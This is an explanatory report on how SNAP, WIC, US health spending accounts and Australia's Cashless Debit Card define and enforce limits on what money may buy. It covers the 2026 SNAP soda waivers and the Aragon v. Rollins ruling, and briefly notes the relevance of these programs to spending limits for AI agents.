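# Restricted-use benefit payments as evidence on enforcing what money may buy

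## Four programs that limit what money may buy

A restricted-use payment is money that its provider lets people spend only on certain goods, or on anything except certain goods. Food benefits are the most familiar kind. As a compromise between giving out groceries and giving out cash, a government that wants poor households to eat better can load a card with money that buys food and very little else. Tax-favored health accounts do the same for medical bills. A few welfare payments instead let the recipient (the person who holds and spends the money) buy anything except a short list of forbidden goods.

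Enforcing a limit on what money may buy is a practical problem because the agency that supplies the money is not in the shop to watch the purchases. Four programs show how governments have dealt with this. Three are American: SNAP food benefits, WIC food packages and health spending accounts. The fourth, Australia's Cashless Debit Card, began in 2016 and stopped taking new participants in October 2022.

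People who design spending limits for AI agents (AI systems that take actions, here including purchases, on someone's behalf) look to this record because they face a similar problem. An agent's principal, the person or organization whose money it spends, sets a limit and then leaves the shopping to the agent. Benefit agencies have worked this way for decades, with tens of millions of spenders, some of whom had good reason to look for ways around the limits. How much of their experience applies to software is a separate question.

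### SNAP: most food, at approved stores

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly food stamps, is by far the largest of the four. It is meant to increase low-income households' food purchasing power so that they can afford an adequate, low-cost diet, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)* (2026). In fiscal year 2025, an average of 42.4 million people in 22.6 million households took part each month, receiving an average of $188.30 each. The federal government spent $102.6 billion on the program, including $95.8 billion on benefits.

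Those figures have since fallen. By August 2026, SNAP enrollment was down to about 35.8 million people, from 41.4 million a year earlier, and monthly benefits had dropped from $7.79 billion to $6.70 billion. *SNAP Enrollment Drops 5.6 Million as Work Rules Take Hold* (Henderson, 2026) links the fall to a 2025 law that required more adults to work, train or volunteer to keep their benefits.

To set a household's SNAP benefit, the state starts from the maximum for the household's size and subtracts 30 percent of its net income, the share the household is expected to spend on food. A family of three with $400 a month in net income gets $688, which is the $808 maximum minus $120. Only 37.1 percent of SNAP households received the maximum in fiscal 2024. The rest were expected to buy some of their food with their own money, and SNAP's limits apply only to the benefits.

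SNAP recipients may buy nearly any food to prepare and eat at home, along with seeds and plants to grow their own. They may not buy alcohol, tobacco, nonfood goods or, in general, hot food, though nine states let homeless, elderly and disabled recipients use benefits in some restaurants. In certain remote parts of Alaska, the benefit also covers fishing nets, hooks and knives. Some states have recently restricted purchases further. According to *Short-Run Impacts of SNAP Restriction Waivers on Beverage Purchases* (Frisvold and Lozano-Rojas, 2026), the first such limits in the program's history began on January 1, 2026, when five states stopped recipients from using SNAP for sweetened drinks and sugary foods. By late September, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) had approved limits in 18 states, with approvals for five more on hold because of lawsuits.

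Federal and state governments share the work of running SNAP. The states decide who qualifies and issue the benefits, mostly through private vendors, on an electronic benefit transfer (EBT) card. The card works like a debit card, with a balance that recipients spend down over the month. The same card can also hold cash welfare, which recipients may withdraw at a cash machine, but they cannot withdraw SNAP benefits.

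USDA decides which stores can accept benefits. A store has to apply, pass an inspection and show that it is a real food store, either by stocking enough varieties of staple food or by earning more than half its sales from staples. In fiscal 2025, convenience stores made up 44 percent of the 266,876 authorized retailers but took 5 percent of the benefits, while supermarkets and superstores made up 15 percent and took 72 percent. An agency could therefore cover most of the spending by working with a modest number of large stores, many of them in chains, but to cover every seller it would also have to deal with more than 117,000 convenience stores.

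### WIC: a prescribed list

The Special Supplemental Nutrition Program for Women, Infants, and Children (WIC) is smaller and much stricter. It serves low-income women who are pregnant or have recently given birth, and infants and children up to age five, if a health assessment finds them at nutritional risk. *The Food and Nutrition Assistance Landscape* (Hodges and Jones, 2026) puts average participation at 6.9 million people a month in fiscal 2025 and total federal spending at $7.7 billion. More than half of the participants were children aged one to four. Enrollment has since fallen here too, by nearly a quarter of a million participants between October 2025 and February 2026, according to NCCP (2026), a research center on child poverty.

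SNAP gives households money to spend on any eligible food, while WIC mostly gives participants set quantities of specific foods, such as milk, infant cereal and juice, based on their stage of life and nutritional needs. WIC also limits substitutions. Under the revised packages that states were introducing in fiscal 2025, a participant may be able to take yogurt in place of up to 64 ounces of milk, or a $3 voucher in place of juice. Fruit and vegetables are the main exception to the fixed quantities. For these, WIC gives a monthly dollar amount, which in 2025 was $26 for a child, $47 for a pregnant or postpartum woman and $52 for a breastfeeding woman.

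WIC restricts even which manufacturer's infant formula participants may buy, more to control the program's costs than to improve nutrition. Each state WIC agency invites manufacturers to bid for its formula business, selects one, and collects a rebate from that company on the formula participants buy in shops.

Food costs averaged $64.71 per participant per month in fiscal 2025, but NCCP estimates that a single parent with an infant and a young child may get $260 to $380 a month. Infant formula probably explains much of the gap, because it is expensive in stores but costs the state less after the rebate. As with SNAP, the benefit comes on an EBT card that works only at authorized retailers, and state agencies run the program day to day.

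### Health accounts: one purpose, two kinds of enforcement

American tax law lets people pay for medical care with untaxed money through three kinds of account. The government supports these accounts by forgoing tax, so they have no benefit budget to compare with SNAP's. Employees often pay from all three with similar-looking debit cards, but the accounts differ in who owns the money, which matters a great deal for enforcement.

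- A flexible spending account (FSA) belongs to an employer's benefit plan. The employee diverts part of her pay into it before tax. Money left at the end of the year is forfeit unless the employer allows a carryover, which Visa, the card network, gives as up to $660 in its guide for employers.
- A health reimbursement arrangement (HRA) also belongs to the employer, who supplies all of the money and decides how much of an unspent balance the employee may keep for the next year.
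- A health savings account (HSA) belongs to the individual, who must have a health plan with a high deductible in order to pay into it. The whole balance rolls over every year, and the owner keeps it when she changes jobs.

Someone has to establish that each purchase made with an FSA or HRA was medical. Sometimes the type of seller is enough. Card networks give every business a four-digit merchant category code that shows what kind of business it is, and a card can work at sellers whose code marks them as doctors, dentists or hospitals. Supermarkets and drug stores sell both medical and non-medical goods, so the tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), requires them to have a system that identifies eligible products before it will treat a card payment there as proven at the time of sale. If neither method shows that the purchase was medical, the employee may have to send in a receipt.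 Proof of this kind, given after the purchase, is called substantiation.

The owner of an HSA decides for herself whether an expense is eligible, and reports her withdrawals on her tax return. If she withdraws more than she spent on eligible medical costs, she owes income tax on the excess plus an additional 20 percent of it. For example, if she withdraws $1,000 in a year and has $700 of eligible expenses, the remaining $300 is taxed as income and she owes an extra $60.

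Visa describes this test as a comparison of totals, so an owner who buys a $300 television with her HSA card owes nothing if she also paid $300 of eligible medical bills out of her own pocket and never reimbursed herself. The same television bought with an FSA card would be ineligible whatever else she had paid for, because the FSA rule applies to each purchase. The HSA rule applies to the total withdrawn, so nobody needs to see what an HSA owner bought unless the authorities later question her return.

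### Australia's Cashless Debit Card: anything except

Australia instead banned a few kinds of purchase and allowed everything else. The Cashless Debit Card was a form of income management, the Australian policy of placing part of a person's welfare payment under spending limits, by compulsion or by choice. For most people on the card, it was compulsory. The government put up to 80 percent of their income support into a restricted account, which they spent with a debit card that could not be used to withdraw cash or pay for alcohol, gambling or cash-like products such as gift cards. They received the rest as ordinary money, so a person on $1,000 a month with the full 80 percent restricted had $800 on the card and $200 to use as she liked.

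ANAO, the Australian national audit office, records the card's stated objective as helping people manage their finances and encouraging socially responsible behavior. Researchers at the University of Adelaide, who evaluated the card for the government in its first three trial areas, described the aim more bluntly as tackling the misuse of alcohol, drugs and gambling. Drug dealers have no category code for a bank to block, so the card could affect drug use only by leaving people with less cash.

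The program began as a trial in 2016, in and around Ceduna in South Australia and in the East Kimberley in Western Australia, and later spread to other regions, including the Goldfields, Bundaberg and Hervey Bay, and the Northern Territory. It stayed small, with 16,616 participants on September 30, 2022, the day before it closed to new entrants. SNAP had more than two thousand times as many at the time. The Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy, and a private company, Indue, provided the account and the card under contract.

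### How a card payment goes through

All four programs now rely on cards, and what a program can enforce at the moment of sale depends on the information sent with a card payment. For example, a shopper might buy a chicken and a bottle of wine at a supermarket for $40 in all and pay with an ordinary debit card.

1. The store's till adds up the goods. The payment terminal reads the card and prepares an authorization request, which contains the card number, the amount of $40, the identity of the store and its merchant category code.
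2. The request passes through the store's bank and the card network to the issuer, the bank or company that provided the card.
3. The issuer checks that the card is active, that the account has enough money and that the payment breaks none of the rules attached to the account. It then approves or refuses the whole amount.
4. The answer returns to the terminal, usually within seconds. If the issuer has approved, the shopper leaves with the goods and the money moves between the banks afterward.

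The payment request does not list the chicken or the wine. The list of goods is in the till and on the paper receipt, while the issuer normally learns only that this card is being used to pay $40 to this supermarket. With that information, the issuer can impose a merchant-level block, which accepts or refuses a payment based on the seller. Such a block stops purchases at a liquor store quite reliably, but it cannot stop the wine at the supermarket without also stopping the chicken. Similarly, blocking pubs to prevent beer purchases also blocks pub lunches.

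Restricting a payment to particular products requires an item-level check, in which the seller's system compares each product in the basket with a list before the payment goes ahead. With FSA and HRA cards, for example, the store's system separates eligible health products from the rest and puts the result into extra fields of the standard payment request, which the issuer uses to decide whether to approve the payment. Stores must install and maintain the equipment for this, and someone must keep the product list up to date.

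### Who has to cooperate

Every such purchase involves four parties, and the limit works only as well as they carry it out. The provider supplies the money or tax relief and sets the limit. The recipient chooses the goods, the seller hands them over, and the issuer releases the payment.

| Program | Provider | Recipient | Seller | Issuer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAP | USDA, with the states | Low-income household | Store authorized by USDA | State agency, through a private vendor |
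| WIC | USDA, with the states | Woman, infant or young child at nutritional risk | Authorized store | State agency |
| FSA and HRA | Employer, under tax rules | Employee | Health care business, or a shop that can identify eligible products | Card company working with the plan's administrator |
| HSA | Account owner or employer, under tax rules | Account owner | Any business that takes the card | Bank or other account provider |
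| Cashless Debit Card | Australian government | Person on income support in a chosen region | Any business outside the blocked categories | Indue |

Enforcement is difficult because one party knows what is being bought and another can refuse the payment. The seller can see the wine, but it earns money by selling it and may not want to enforce somebody else's rule. The issuer can refuse the payment but cannot see the wine. The recipient knows exactly what she bought, and on an HSA the system largely trusts her to report it. The provider wrote the rule but usually hears about a purchase later, if at all.

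Supervision can be split in the same way. In SNAP, the states oversee recipients and USDA oversees stores, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025), a brief on errors and fraud. When a shopkeeper illegally buys a customer's benefits for cash, USDA is responsible for catching and punishing the shopkeeper, and a state agency is responsible for catching and punishing the customer.

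## Deciding which purchases to allow

Before a shop or a card company can enforce a limit, the provider has to decide which purchases to allow. It can list what the money may buy, as WIC does, or what it may not buy, as Australia did with the Cashless Debit Card. It can also name a purpose and allow any purchase that serves it, as US tax law does for health accounts.

An allowed list suits a provider that knows exactly what it wants people to buy. Federal rules set nutritional standards for each type of WIC food, and each state picks the brands and package sizes its participants may buy. Participants can't use their benefits for anything else, including a new cereal that meets the standards but that no official has reviewed. An allowed list therefore errs mostly by refusing suitable goods. This problem is manageable for WIC because the program covers only a few kinds of food, but an agency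 that tried to list everything a family eats would have to review tens of thousands of products.

A barred list errs in the other direction, because it allows a new product until somebody bars it. It leaves far more choice to the recipient and takes less work to write. It works best where the law already defines the forbidden goods. Australia did not have to define alcohol or gambling for its card, because businesses already needed licenses to sell them. The usual weakness of a barred list is that it leaves out close substitutes. Allcott, Finkelstein and colleagues found in *The Effects of SNAP Sugary Drink Restrictions on Consumption and Welfare* (2026) that when some American states barred only certain sugary drinks from SNAP, recipients partly switched to sugary drinks that were still allowed.

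A rule based on purpose can take a person's circumstances into account. An air purifier may be medical equipment for a man with severe asthma and a household appliance for his neighbor, and a list of allowed products has to treat both purchases the same way. But nobody can tell the purpose from the product alone, so someone has to vouch for it.

SNAP's basic rule is its legal definition of food, which allows a very broad range of purchases and bars a short list of items. When Congress created the program in 1964, the House version of the bill would have barred sugary drinks as well. The final law did not, and politicians have been trying to bar them ever since.

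### Why USDA refused before 2025

Until 2025, USDA turned down every state and city that asked to narrow the list of allowed purchases. Allcott and colleagues describe the main cases. Minnesota asked in 2003 to exclude candy, soda and other junk food, and USDA answered that any definition of junk food would be too arbitrary and that the limits would stigmatize recipients. New York City asked in 2010 to exclude sugary drinks, but USDA thought the plan too complex to carry out and its effect on obesity unclear. The Obama administration rejected a request from Maine made in 2015, and the first Trump administration rejected another made in 2017.

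In its refusals, USDA also raised practical objections, according to *States' SNAP Food Choice Restrictions* (Plata-Nino and Hartline-Grafton 2026), an analysis for FRAC, an anti-hunger group that opposes the limits. USDA worried about the burden on stores and state agencies, and about whether benefits would still work smoothly across state lines. It also complained that the states had not planned evaluations that could show whether the limits worked.

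USDA's position changed with its leadership. On February 13, 2025, the day she took office, Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins invited states to propose reforms that would promote healthy eating, and her department then sent them a template for requesting food restrictions. The administration also told states that requesting a restriction would count in their favor when they applied to a new $50 billion rural health fund.

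Of the old objections, the worry about arbitrary definitions has proved the best founded. New York's critics were probably too doubtful that recipients would respond, since purchases of the barred drinks fell once the limits began. The evaluations remain weak, though. Colorado proposed to survey a convenience sample of recipients before and after its limit began, and stated in its request that this kind of study cannot establish cause and effect.

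### What the 23 states bar

USDA approved limits in 23 states through waivers of the federal definition of food. All 23 states exclude regular soda. As of July 2026, Allcott and colleagues counted 18 that also exclude diet soda, 15 that exclude candy and 12 that exclude fruit drinks. A federal court struck down five of the approvals in June. The table below sorts the states by the categories and dates in USDA's *SNAP Food Restriction Waivers*, as updated on November 12, 2026.

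| What the state bars | In force by November 1, 2026 | Due to start in 2027 or 2028 | Approval struck down in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweetened drinks only | Utah, Virginia | Hawaii, Ohio, Wyoming | Colorado, Nebraska, West Virginia |
| Sweetened drinks and candy | Arkansas, Idaho, Indiana, Louisiana, North Dakota, Oklahoma, South Carolina, Texas | Kansas, Nevada | |
| Sweetened drinks, candy and prepared desserts | Florida, Montana | Missouri | |
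| A broader class of sweetened or taxable foods | | | Iowa, Tennessee |

States in the same row can have quite different rules. Wyoming's limit applies only to carbonated drinks, while Ohio's covers everything from a soda fountain. Arkansas, Florida, Louisiana, Montana, North Dakota and South Carolina name energy drinks separately, as Nebraska does. Arkansas also bars fruit and vegetable drinks with less than 50 percent natural juice.

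The exact wording matters more than the category. The five states that ended up in court had each chosen a different test:

- Colorado barred any nonalcoholic drink with a natural or artificial sweetener, unless it contained milk or a milk substitute or was more than half juice.
- West Virginia barred only carbonated sweetened drinks.
- Nebraska did the same, and added energy drinks, which it defined partly by their stimulants and partly by whether the maker had formulated them to boost energy or alertness.
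- Tennessee went by the order of ingredients. A processed food was out if sugar or corn syrup came first on the label, and a drink was out if carbonated water and sugar were the first two ingredients.
- Iowa used its sales tax law, so that SNAP would cover only the foods the state does not tax.

Uncarbonated lemonade can have as much sugar as cola. SNAP would have paid for the lemonade in West Virginia, Nebraska and Tennessee, but not in Colorado or Iowa. It would have covered diet cola in Tennessee, but not in Colorado, Nebraska or West Virginia.

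Iowa's test relied on tax rules that grocers already had to know, and Tennessee's would in principle let a clerk settle an argument by reading the label. But Iowa's legislators wrote the tax rules to raise money, and the rules are an odd guide to nutrition. A granola bar is taxable, like candy, unless it contains flour. Under Tennessee's test, two careful people could disagree about the first ingredient in an ordinary chocolate bar, because the label may begin with "milk chocolate" and then list sugar, in parentheses, as the first ingredient of the chocolate.

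Candy has been the hardest category to define. *SNAP Chaos* (Brown and Muradyants, 2026), a note for retailers from the law firm Holland & Knight, gives an example from an analysis by the legal news service Law360. SNAP recipients could buy a chocolate-covered granola bar in Idaho, and Louisiana explicitly allowed it, but recipients in Oklahoma could not buy the same bar. USDA had warned Minnesota about this kind of result more than twenty years earlier.

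Definitions also keep changing. USDA's *Nevada SNAP Food Restriction Waiver* (2026) records that the agency approved Nevada's limit on March 4, 2026, and a revised definition on April 22. The limit does not begin until February 2028.

### *Aragon v. Rollins*

In March 2026, five SNAP recipients, one each from Colorado, Iowa, Nebraska, Tennessee and West Virginia, sued USDA for approving their states' limits. Several relied on the barred products to manage a medical condition. On June 22, in *Aragon v. Rollins* (2026), Judge Amy Berman Jackson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in their favor and canceled all five approvals. She stressed that she was not deciding whether the limits were a good idea.

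The main dispute was over the source of USDA's authority to change the definition of food, which Congress had written into the statute. USDA relied on a section, first passed in 1977, that lets the Secretary run pilot projects that might make SNAP more efficient and improve the delivery of benefits, and waive "any requirement" of the law as far as a project needs it. USDA argued that the program would be more efficient if recipients got better health from the same amount of money.

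The judge rejected that reading. The section refers to the program's efficiency, which she took to mean running it more smoothly and cheaply. Its permitted aims include better administration and more self-sufficient recipients, but not better health. Most importantly, Congress added a separate section in 2008 for pilot projects on diet and obesity. The new section sets stricter conditions, including public selection criteria and a rigorous evaluation, and gives the Secretary no power to waive the definition of food. Congress would have had little reason to write it if the older section already covered health projects.

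USDA replied that the two sections could work together, with the newer one requiring certain health projects and the older one permitting many others. The judge found this illogical because it would let the Secretary avoid the strict conditions whenever she liked. Courts also generally hold that a specific provision prevails over a general one.

She added that the limits made SNAP less efficient in the ordinary sense. For example, a warehouse filling online orders for customers in Iowa, Nebraska and Colorado would have had to apply three definitions of food, depending on which state issued the customer's card.

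This reasoning is strong, but an appeals court could read the law differently. "Any requirement" is broad language, and the older section says that projects must be consistent with SNAP's goal of raising levels of nutrition. The court could give those words more weight than the judge did. A few weeks before the ruling, Plata-Nino and Hartline-Grafton had argued against the broad reading, on the grounds that a definition fixes what the program is and so is not a "requirement". If the ruling stands, USDA can still pay recipients extra for buying fruit and vegetables, which the 2008 section expressly allows, but a ban on soda would probably need an act of Congress.

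The judge also found that USDA had broken one of its own regulations. The department must publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, at least 30 days before a pilot project likely to have a significant impact on the public, but it published none. On December 30, 2025, two days before the first limits took effect, it issued a memo saying that the rule did not apply, partly because recipients could still buy the barred items with cash. The judge pointed out that West Virginia's limit alone applied to all 273,981 recipients in the state, and that the Secretary had called such limits historic.

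She declined, however, to issue an injunction, reasoning that canceling the approvals already gave the plaintiffs what they wanted. As a result, no order directly barred USDA from approving similar limits again. The ruling also did not affect the other 18 states, whose recipients were not part of the case, even though USDA's template had pointed states to the same 1977 section.

### New approvals after the ruling

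USDA responded that it would not back down, according to the trade publication Grocery Dive (2026). Nebraska submitted a new request on September 1, according to USDA. This time the department published a notice and took comments. Sanders (2026) reported in *SNAP Food Waiver Facing Legal Challenge In 5 States* that it received 58 comments, most of them opposed, decided that none was significant, and approved the new limit on November 30, to start on January 1, 2027. USDA's table, last updated before the approval, listed a target of December 1, with candy to follow in March.

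The notice addresses the judge's second objection but not her first. The plaintiffs' lawyers argue that the new approval rests on the same section of the law that she held could not support the old one. On December 1 they asked the court to block new limits in all five states until an appeal is over, according to *SNAP Advocates Seek to Prevent Re-Approval of Unlawful SNAP Food Restriction Waivers* (2026) by NCLEJ, one of the two organizations representing the plaintiffs. In early December the motion was still pending, as were new requests from Iowa, Tennessee and West Virginia. The same lawyers have also filed a class action against the limits in the other 18 states.

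In November, Colorado Governor Jared Polis approved a modified limit on soda and energy drinks, with exemptions for products such as chocolate milk, baby formula and meal-replacement drinks for weight loss. The exemptions make the rule less strict but longer, and the weight-loss exemption depends partly on what the drink is for.

### Medical purpose and the letters that prove it

Under the tax rules for health accounts, whether a purchase is allowed depends only on its purpose. It must be for medical care, which means the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention of disease, or something meant to affect a structure or function of the body. Purchases that merely benefit a person's general health do not count.

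Many products are easy to classify. Bandages and insulin qualify no matter who buys them, and over-the-counter medicines have qualified without a prescription since 2020. Toothpaste does not qualify, even though it prevents tooth decay. Purchases such as humidifiers, massages and gym memberships are difficult to classify because most people buy them for ordinary reasons but a few need them as treatment.

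For these, a patient can get a letter of medical necessity, in which a doctor or other licensed clinician names the patient's condition, recommends a product or service to treat it, and usually says how long the patient will need it. An employee with an FSA sends the letter and the receipt to the plan's administrator, who decides whether to pay. The owner of an HSA just keeps the letter in case the IRS asks for it.

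Several businesses now supply these letters online. The best known include Truemed and Flex, which work with sellers of exercise equipment, supplements and other wellness goods. A shopper typically fills in a health questionnaire at checkout, and a clinician reviews her answers. If the clinician approves, she gets a letter and can use her health account. A shopper whose marginal tax rate is 30 percent would save about $300 on a $1,000 exercise bike, so both she and the seller have good reason to want the letter.

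The case for this service is reasonable. Prevention is part of the legal definition, exercise treats some diseases, and a patient with high blood pressure should not need an expensive appointment to prove she has it. But the process starts from a product the shopper already wants. The clinician may know only what the shopper has typed, and the shopper can usually guess which answers will help.

In March 2024, the IRS warned that some companies were wrongly telling people that a doctor's note based only on self-reported health information could turn ordinary spending on food, wellness or exercise into a medical expense. It gave the example of a man with diabetes who wants to eat fewer carbohydrates. He pays a company for a note and submits his grocery bill to his FSA. The FSA rejects the claim, since food is not a medical expense just because it is healthy. The IRS added that a plan that pays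 for nonmedical items can lose its tax status, which would make even its payments for medical care taxable.

Under the IRS's guidance from the year before, food counts only if it treats an illness, does not satisfy normal nutritional needs, and has a physician's support. Even then, only the extra cost over ordinary food counts. If a patient with celiac disease pays $8 for a gluten-free loaf and an ordinary loaf costs $3, she can claim at most $5. A gym membership can qualify if its sole purpose is to treat a disease that a physician has diagnosed or to follow a prescribed course of physical therapy.

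A letter can be good evidence, but it is not conclusive. An FSA's administrator may check whether the facts support it, to protect the plan's tax status, so a weak letter is much more useful with an HSA.

### The same five products under each rule

The table below applies each program's rule to five supermarket products. It includes Iowa's SNAP limit as it stood before the June ruling. The entries follow the text of the rules, but a store's till might be set up differently.

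| Product | WIC | SNAP, federal rule | SNAP, Iowa's limit | FSA | Cashless Debit Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole milk | Yes, for a one-year-old | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chocolate-covered granola bar | No | Yes | Only if it contains flour | No | Yes |
| Still lemonade, 10 percent juice | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Near-beer | No | Probably | No | No | Yes, but not from a liquor store |
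| Oral rehydration drink | No | Yes, if labeled as a food | Probably not | Depends on why she needs it | Yes |

The milk and the lemonade should cause few arguments. WIC generally provides whole milk for one-year-olds and lower-fat milk for older children and women, but the clerk does not have to judge anyone's age because the household's benefit record contains the details.

The granola bar is harder to classify because a clerk in Iowa has to find out whether it contains flour, and if the label lists oats ground into a powder, clerks might disagree about whether that counts. Near-beer can contain a trace of alcohol, so a cautious clerk might refuse it under the federal SNAP rule. Iowa avoided this question by listing near-beer with the soft drinks. An Australian shopper could buy it at a supermarket but not at a liquor store, where the merchant-level block applied.

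Reasonable people could disagree most about the rehydration drink. One of the *Aragon* plaintiffs, an Iowa man with diabetes and kidney disease, told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that the state's limit stopped him from using SNAP to buy Pedialyte, one such drink, which he used to stay hydrated. A clerk who went by the ingredients would refuse it as a sweetened drink, while another might consider it closer to medicine. Under the FSA rule, a parent buying it for a child with a stomach bug has a good claim, but a runner buying it for a hot afternoon does not. The clerk cannot tell the two buyers apart, so in practice the store's system has to treat both purchases the same way.

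## Checking a purchase at the till

To enforce a provider's rule, the card's issuer can refuse certain sellers, the store's till can compare the goods with a list, or the provider can let the payment through and ask for proof later. Any of these checks can pass an item that the rule bars or refuse one that it allows. Making a check stricter usually reduces the first kind of error but increases the second. Reducing both requires better information about the goods.

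### Blocking the seller

A merchant-level block requires no work from the store. The issuer keeps a list of barred merchant category codes and refuses any payment request that carries one of them. According to *Merchant Authorization Controls (MAC)*, US government guidance on official purchase cards, the seller's bank assigns the code, which reflects the seller's main line of business. The Defense Department blocks a department-wide list of codes on its employees' purchase cards.

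A block of this kind misses wine in a supermarket basket, and it also fails when the bank has chosen the wrong code for a shop. Revolut's *Why are some merchants restricted?* tells parents that the block on the company's card for under-18s does not stop a child from buying alcohol at a shop whose business type is registered inaccurately.

Australia's Cashless Debit Card relied on these codes. The card did not work at liquor stores, betting shops or clubs with poker machines, but Arthur (2017) noted on the Australian Parliament's website that cardholders could still buy lottery tickets and scratch cards from shops such as newsagents. Reducing gambling was one of the card's main purposes, so this gap mattered.

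The government had tried the opposite approach with the BasicsCard, its older income management card, which worked only at sellers that had signed an agreement. In 2020, about 17,000 merchants accepted the BasicsCard, while the Cashless Debit Card worked at more than 900,000 payment terminals, according to the Department of Social Services' *Cashless Debit Card Final Assessment Regulation Impact Statement*. One merchant can have many terminals, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the newer card clearly reached far more shops. For online shopping, the department at first kept a list of approved sellers, but it later switched to blocking only barred sellers, as it did in shops.

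### Shops that sell both allowed and barred goods

Most Australian sellers were easy to classify because they sold either no barred goods or little else. The difficult cases were what officials called mixed merchants, such as a pub that served meals or a grocer that stocked wine. Indue, the card's issuer, could block the card at the whole business, block it at only some payment terminals, or leave it working under a contract in which the business agreed to refuse barred purchases. Under such a contract, a clerk usually had to notice the card and remember the rule.

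Unblocking even one business could take a lot of work. The government wanted cardholders in Ceduna to be able to buy meals at the Foreshore Hotel Motel, which was in a blocked category. Arthur reported that Indue had to unblock each of the hotel's terminals by hand, and the department had to issue a legal determination allowing the hotel's staff to decline sales. Supermarkets were a bigger problem because some states let them sell alcohol, and blocking one in a small town could leave cardholders with few affordable places to shop.

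The department's answer was product-level blocking, an item-level check for mixed merchants. It had wanted the software by October 2017, according to iTnews' *Centrelink's big cashless card upgrade gets stuck at the checkout*. Australia Post and the two big supermarket chains, Woolworths and Coles, introduced it in 2018. The Australian National Audit Office's *Implementation and performance of the Cashless Debit Card (CDC) Trial* describes how it works:

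1. A clerk scans the goods, and the till looks for any product that the store has flagged as restricted.
2. If there is one, the till passes the flag to the PIN pad, the device that reads the card.
3. The customer presents a card. With an ordinary bank card, the sale goes ahead as usual.
4. With a Cashless Debit Card, the PIN pad cancels the payment and displays a message about a restricted item. The customer can then remove the item, pay for it with other money or give up the purchase.

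The refusal happens inside the shop, so the issuer still does not learn what the customer tried to buy. The clerk no longer has to recognize the card, and the minister responsible hoped this would also end complaints about stigma at the checkout. In *Pilot project to improve Cashless Debit Card technology*, Ruston announced a trial at eight smaller businesses and predicted that every Australian business would be able to accept the card if the trial succeeded. By September 2021, only 30 small and medium-sized merchants in the card's regions had the software.

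The check depends on how well each shop flags its products. *SmartCard product level blocking*, Services Australia's instructions for the card that replaced the Cashless Debit Card in March 2023, allows shops to flag items individually or by department. Flagging the whole alcohol department is quick and covers new wines as they are added, but it also blocks any non-alcoholic beer in that department and misses any liqueur listed under desserts. Officials confirmed in evidence reported by OpenGov Asia that shops could also override a block.

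In July 2023, the department reported that the technology had eventually spread to about 8,000 stores, mostly because large chains had joined. But a later audit by the Australian National Audit Office found that officials monitored completed payments and did not proactively test whether the blocks worked. Through this monitoring, officials found in November 2023 that a hospitality venue in the Northern Territory had not properly coded its alcohol and tobacco as restricted. The December report listed the same venue with the same problem. Without test purchases, officials had no good way to know how many other shops had made this mistake.

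### From barcode to balance in WIC

WIC has the most thorough check of the four programs. The state agency, instead of each store, writes the approved product list, and the till also checks how much of each food the household has left. Under the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *WIC EBT Operating Rules* (2024), a purchase goes as follows:

1. The shopper presents her WIC card and enters her PIN, and the till retrieves her household's remaining benefits. She can also get this balance before she shops and use it as a shopping list.
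2. The clerk scans a product, and the till looks up its barcode number on the state's list. The list gives the food's category, its subcategory and the quantity to deduct. Peanut butter, for instance, is subcategory 002 of category 06, legumes.
3. The till compares that quantity with the balance. It draws first on benefits for the specific food, such as whole milk, and then, if the list permits, on benefits that cover the whole category.
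4. The shopper checks which foods WIC will pay for. She can take a food off the WIC part of the sale if she would rather save the benefit.
5. In states that use magnetic-stripe cards, the till sends the foods to the state's processor, which approves each one and calculates what to pay the store. In states that use chip cards, the till deducts the foods from a balance on the chip, and the store sends in its claim afterward.
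6. The shopper pays for anything else in the basket with other money.

A WIC card, unlike an ordinary debit card, lets the state see which products the store has claimed for, either during the sale or within a few days. The state can therefore check the store's claims against its own list, which Indue could not do in Australia.

The till declines a food if it is not on the list, or if the household has no benefit for it or too little left. If a household has half a gallon of milk left and the shopper brings a gallon, WIC pays for none of it, because the rules do not let her split the price of one item between WIC and cash. She has to pay for the gallon herself or go back for a smaller carton. The fruit and vegetable benefit is the exception because it is in dollars. With $5 left, she can buy a $6 bag of grapes by adding $1 of her own.

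The list can also be out of date. States make it available daily, and stores must apply a new version within 48 hours, so a till may reject a newly approved cereal, or accept a recently removed one, for up to two days. If the latest file is corrupt, the store goes back to the last good one.

Fresh produce is harder to check because stores often use their own codes for it. Each store must match its codes to those on the state's list. With the state's permission, it can instead match all its produce to a single code, 4469, which the federal agency created for this. This makes the list shorter, but the state's records then show only that the household bought some fruit or vegetables. A careless match could also let through an item that is neither a fruit nor a vegetable.

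The rules require testing because a fault in a till could affect every WIC purchase in a chain. A store's system must pass before the store can join the program, and each basic type of system must pass again at least every four years. States can also make test purchases with live cards. These tests catch faulty software, but a dishonest store can still scan one product and hand over another.

### SNAP tills and the new state limits

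SNAP has no national list of product codes, so each store works out which of its products count as food under the law and flags them in its own system. When a customer pays with an EBT card, the till adds up the flagged goods and requests that amount. In a small shop whose card terminal is separate from the till, the clerk sorts the goods and types in the amount. Either way, the state's processor can check the card, the PIN, the balance and the store, but not the goods.

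This arrangement worked fairly well while a clerk could recognize most of the excluded goods at a glance. The state limits made it harder, because a chain now has to work out which drinks each state's definition covers and keep different flags for the same drink in different states.

Under USDA's guidance of December 30, 2025, a store that customers can walk into applies the restrictions of the state where it is located to every SNAP sale, including online orders filled from its own shelves. A warehouse closed to customers applies the restrictions of the state that issued the card, which it can identify from the card number.

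These rules are practical, but they leave an obvious gap. Indiana bars soda and neighboring Kentucky does not, so an Indiana recipient can drive to a Kentucky supermarket and buy cola with her benefits. If she uses them to order the same cola from a Kentucky warehouse, the warehouse has to refuse the order. A Kentucky recipient cannot buy soda with her benefits in Indiana stores, even though Kentucky allows it.

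Under the guidance, stores are expected to update their tills and train their staff, and they have 90 days after a limit begins before enforcement starts. USDA's undercover investigators then add barred items to their test purchases. A store that sells them a barred item receives a warning letter. After another 30 days, USDA can investigate the store again, and a second violation ends its authorization to accept SNAP. The store can appeal, and USDA waits until the review is over before acting. It can also reapply after its owners sign a statement acknowledging that they must follow the limits. States may run their own test purchases, but only USDA can penalize the store.

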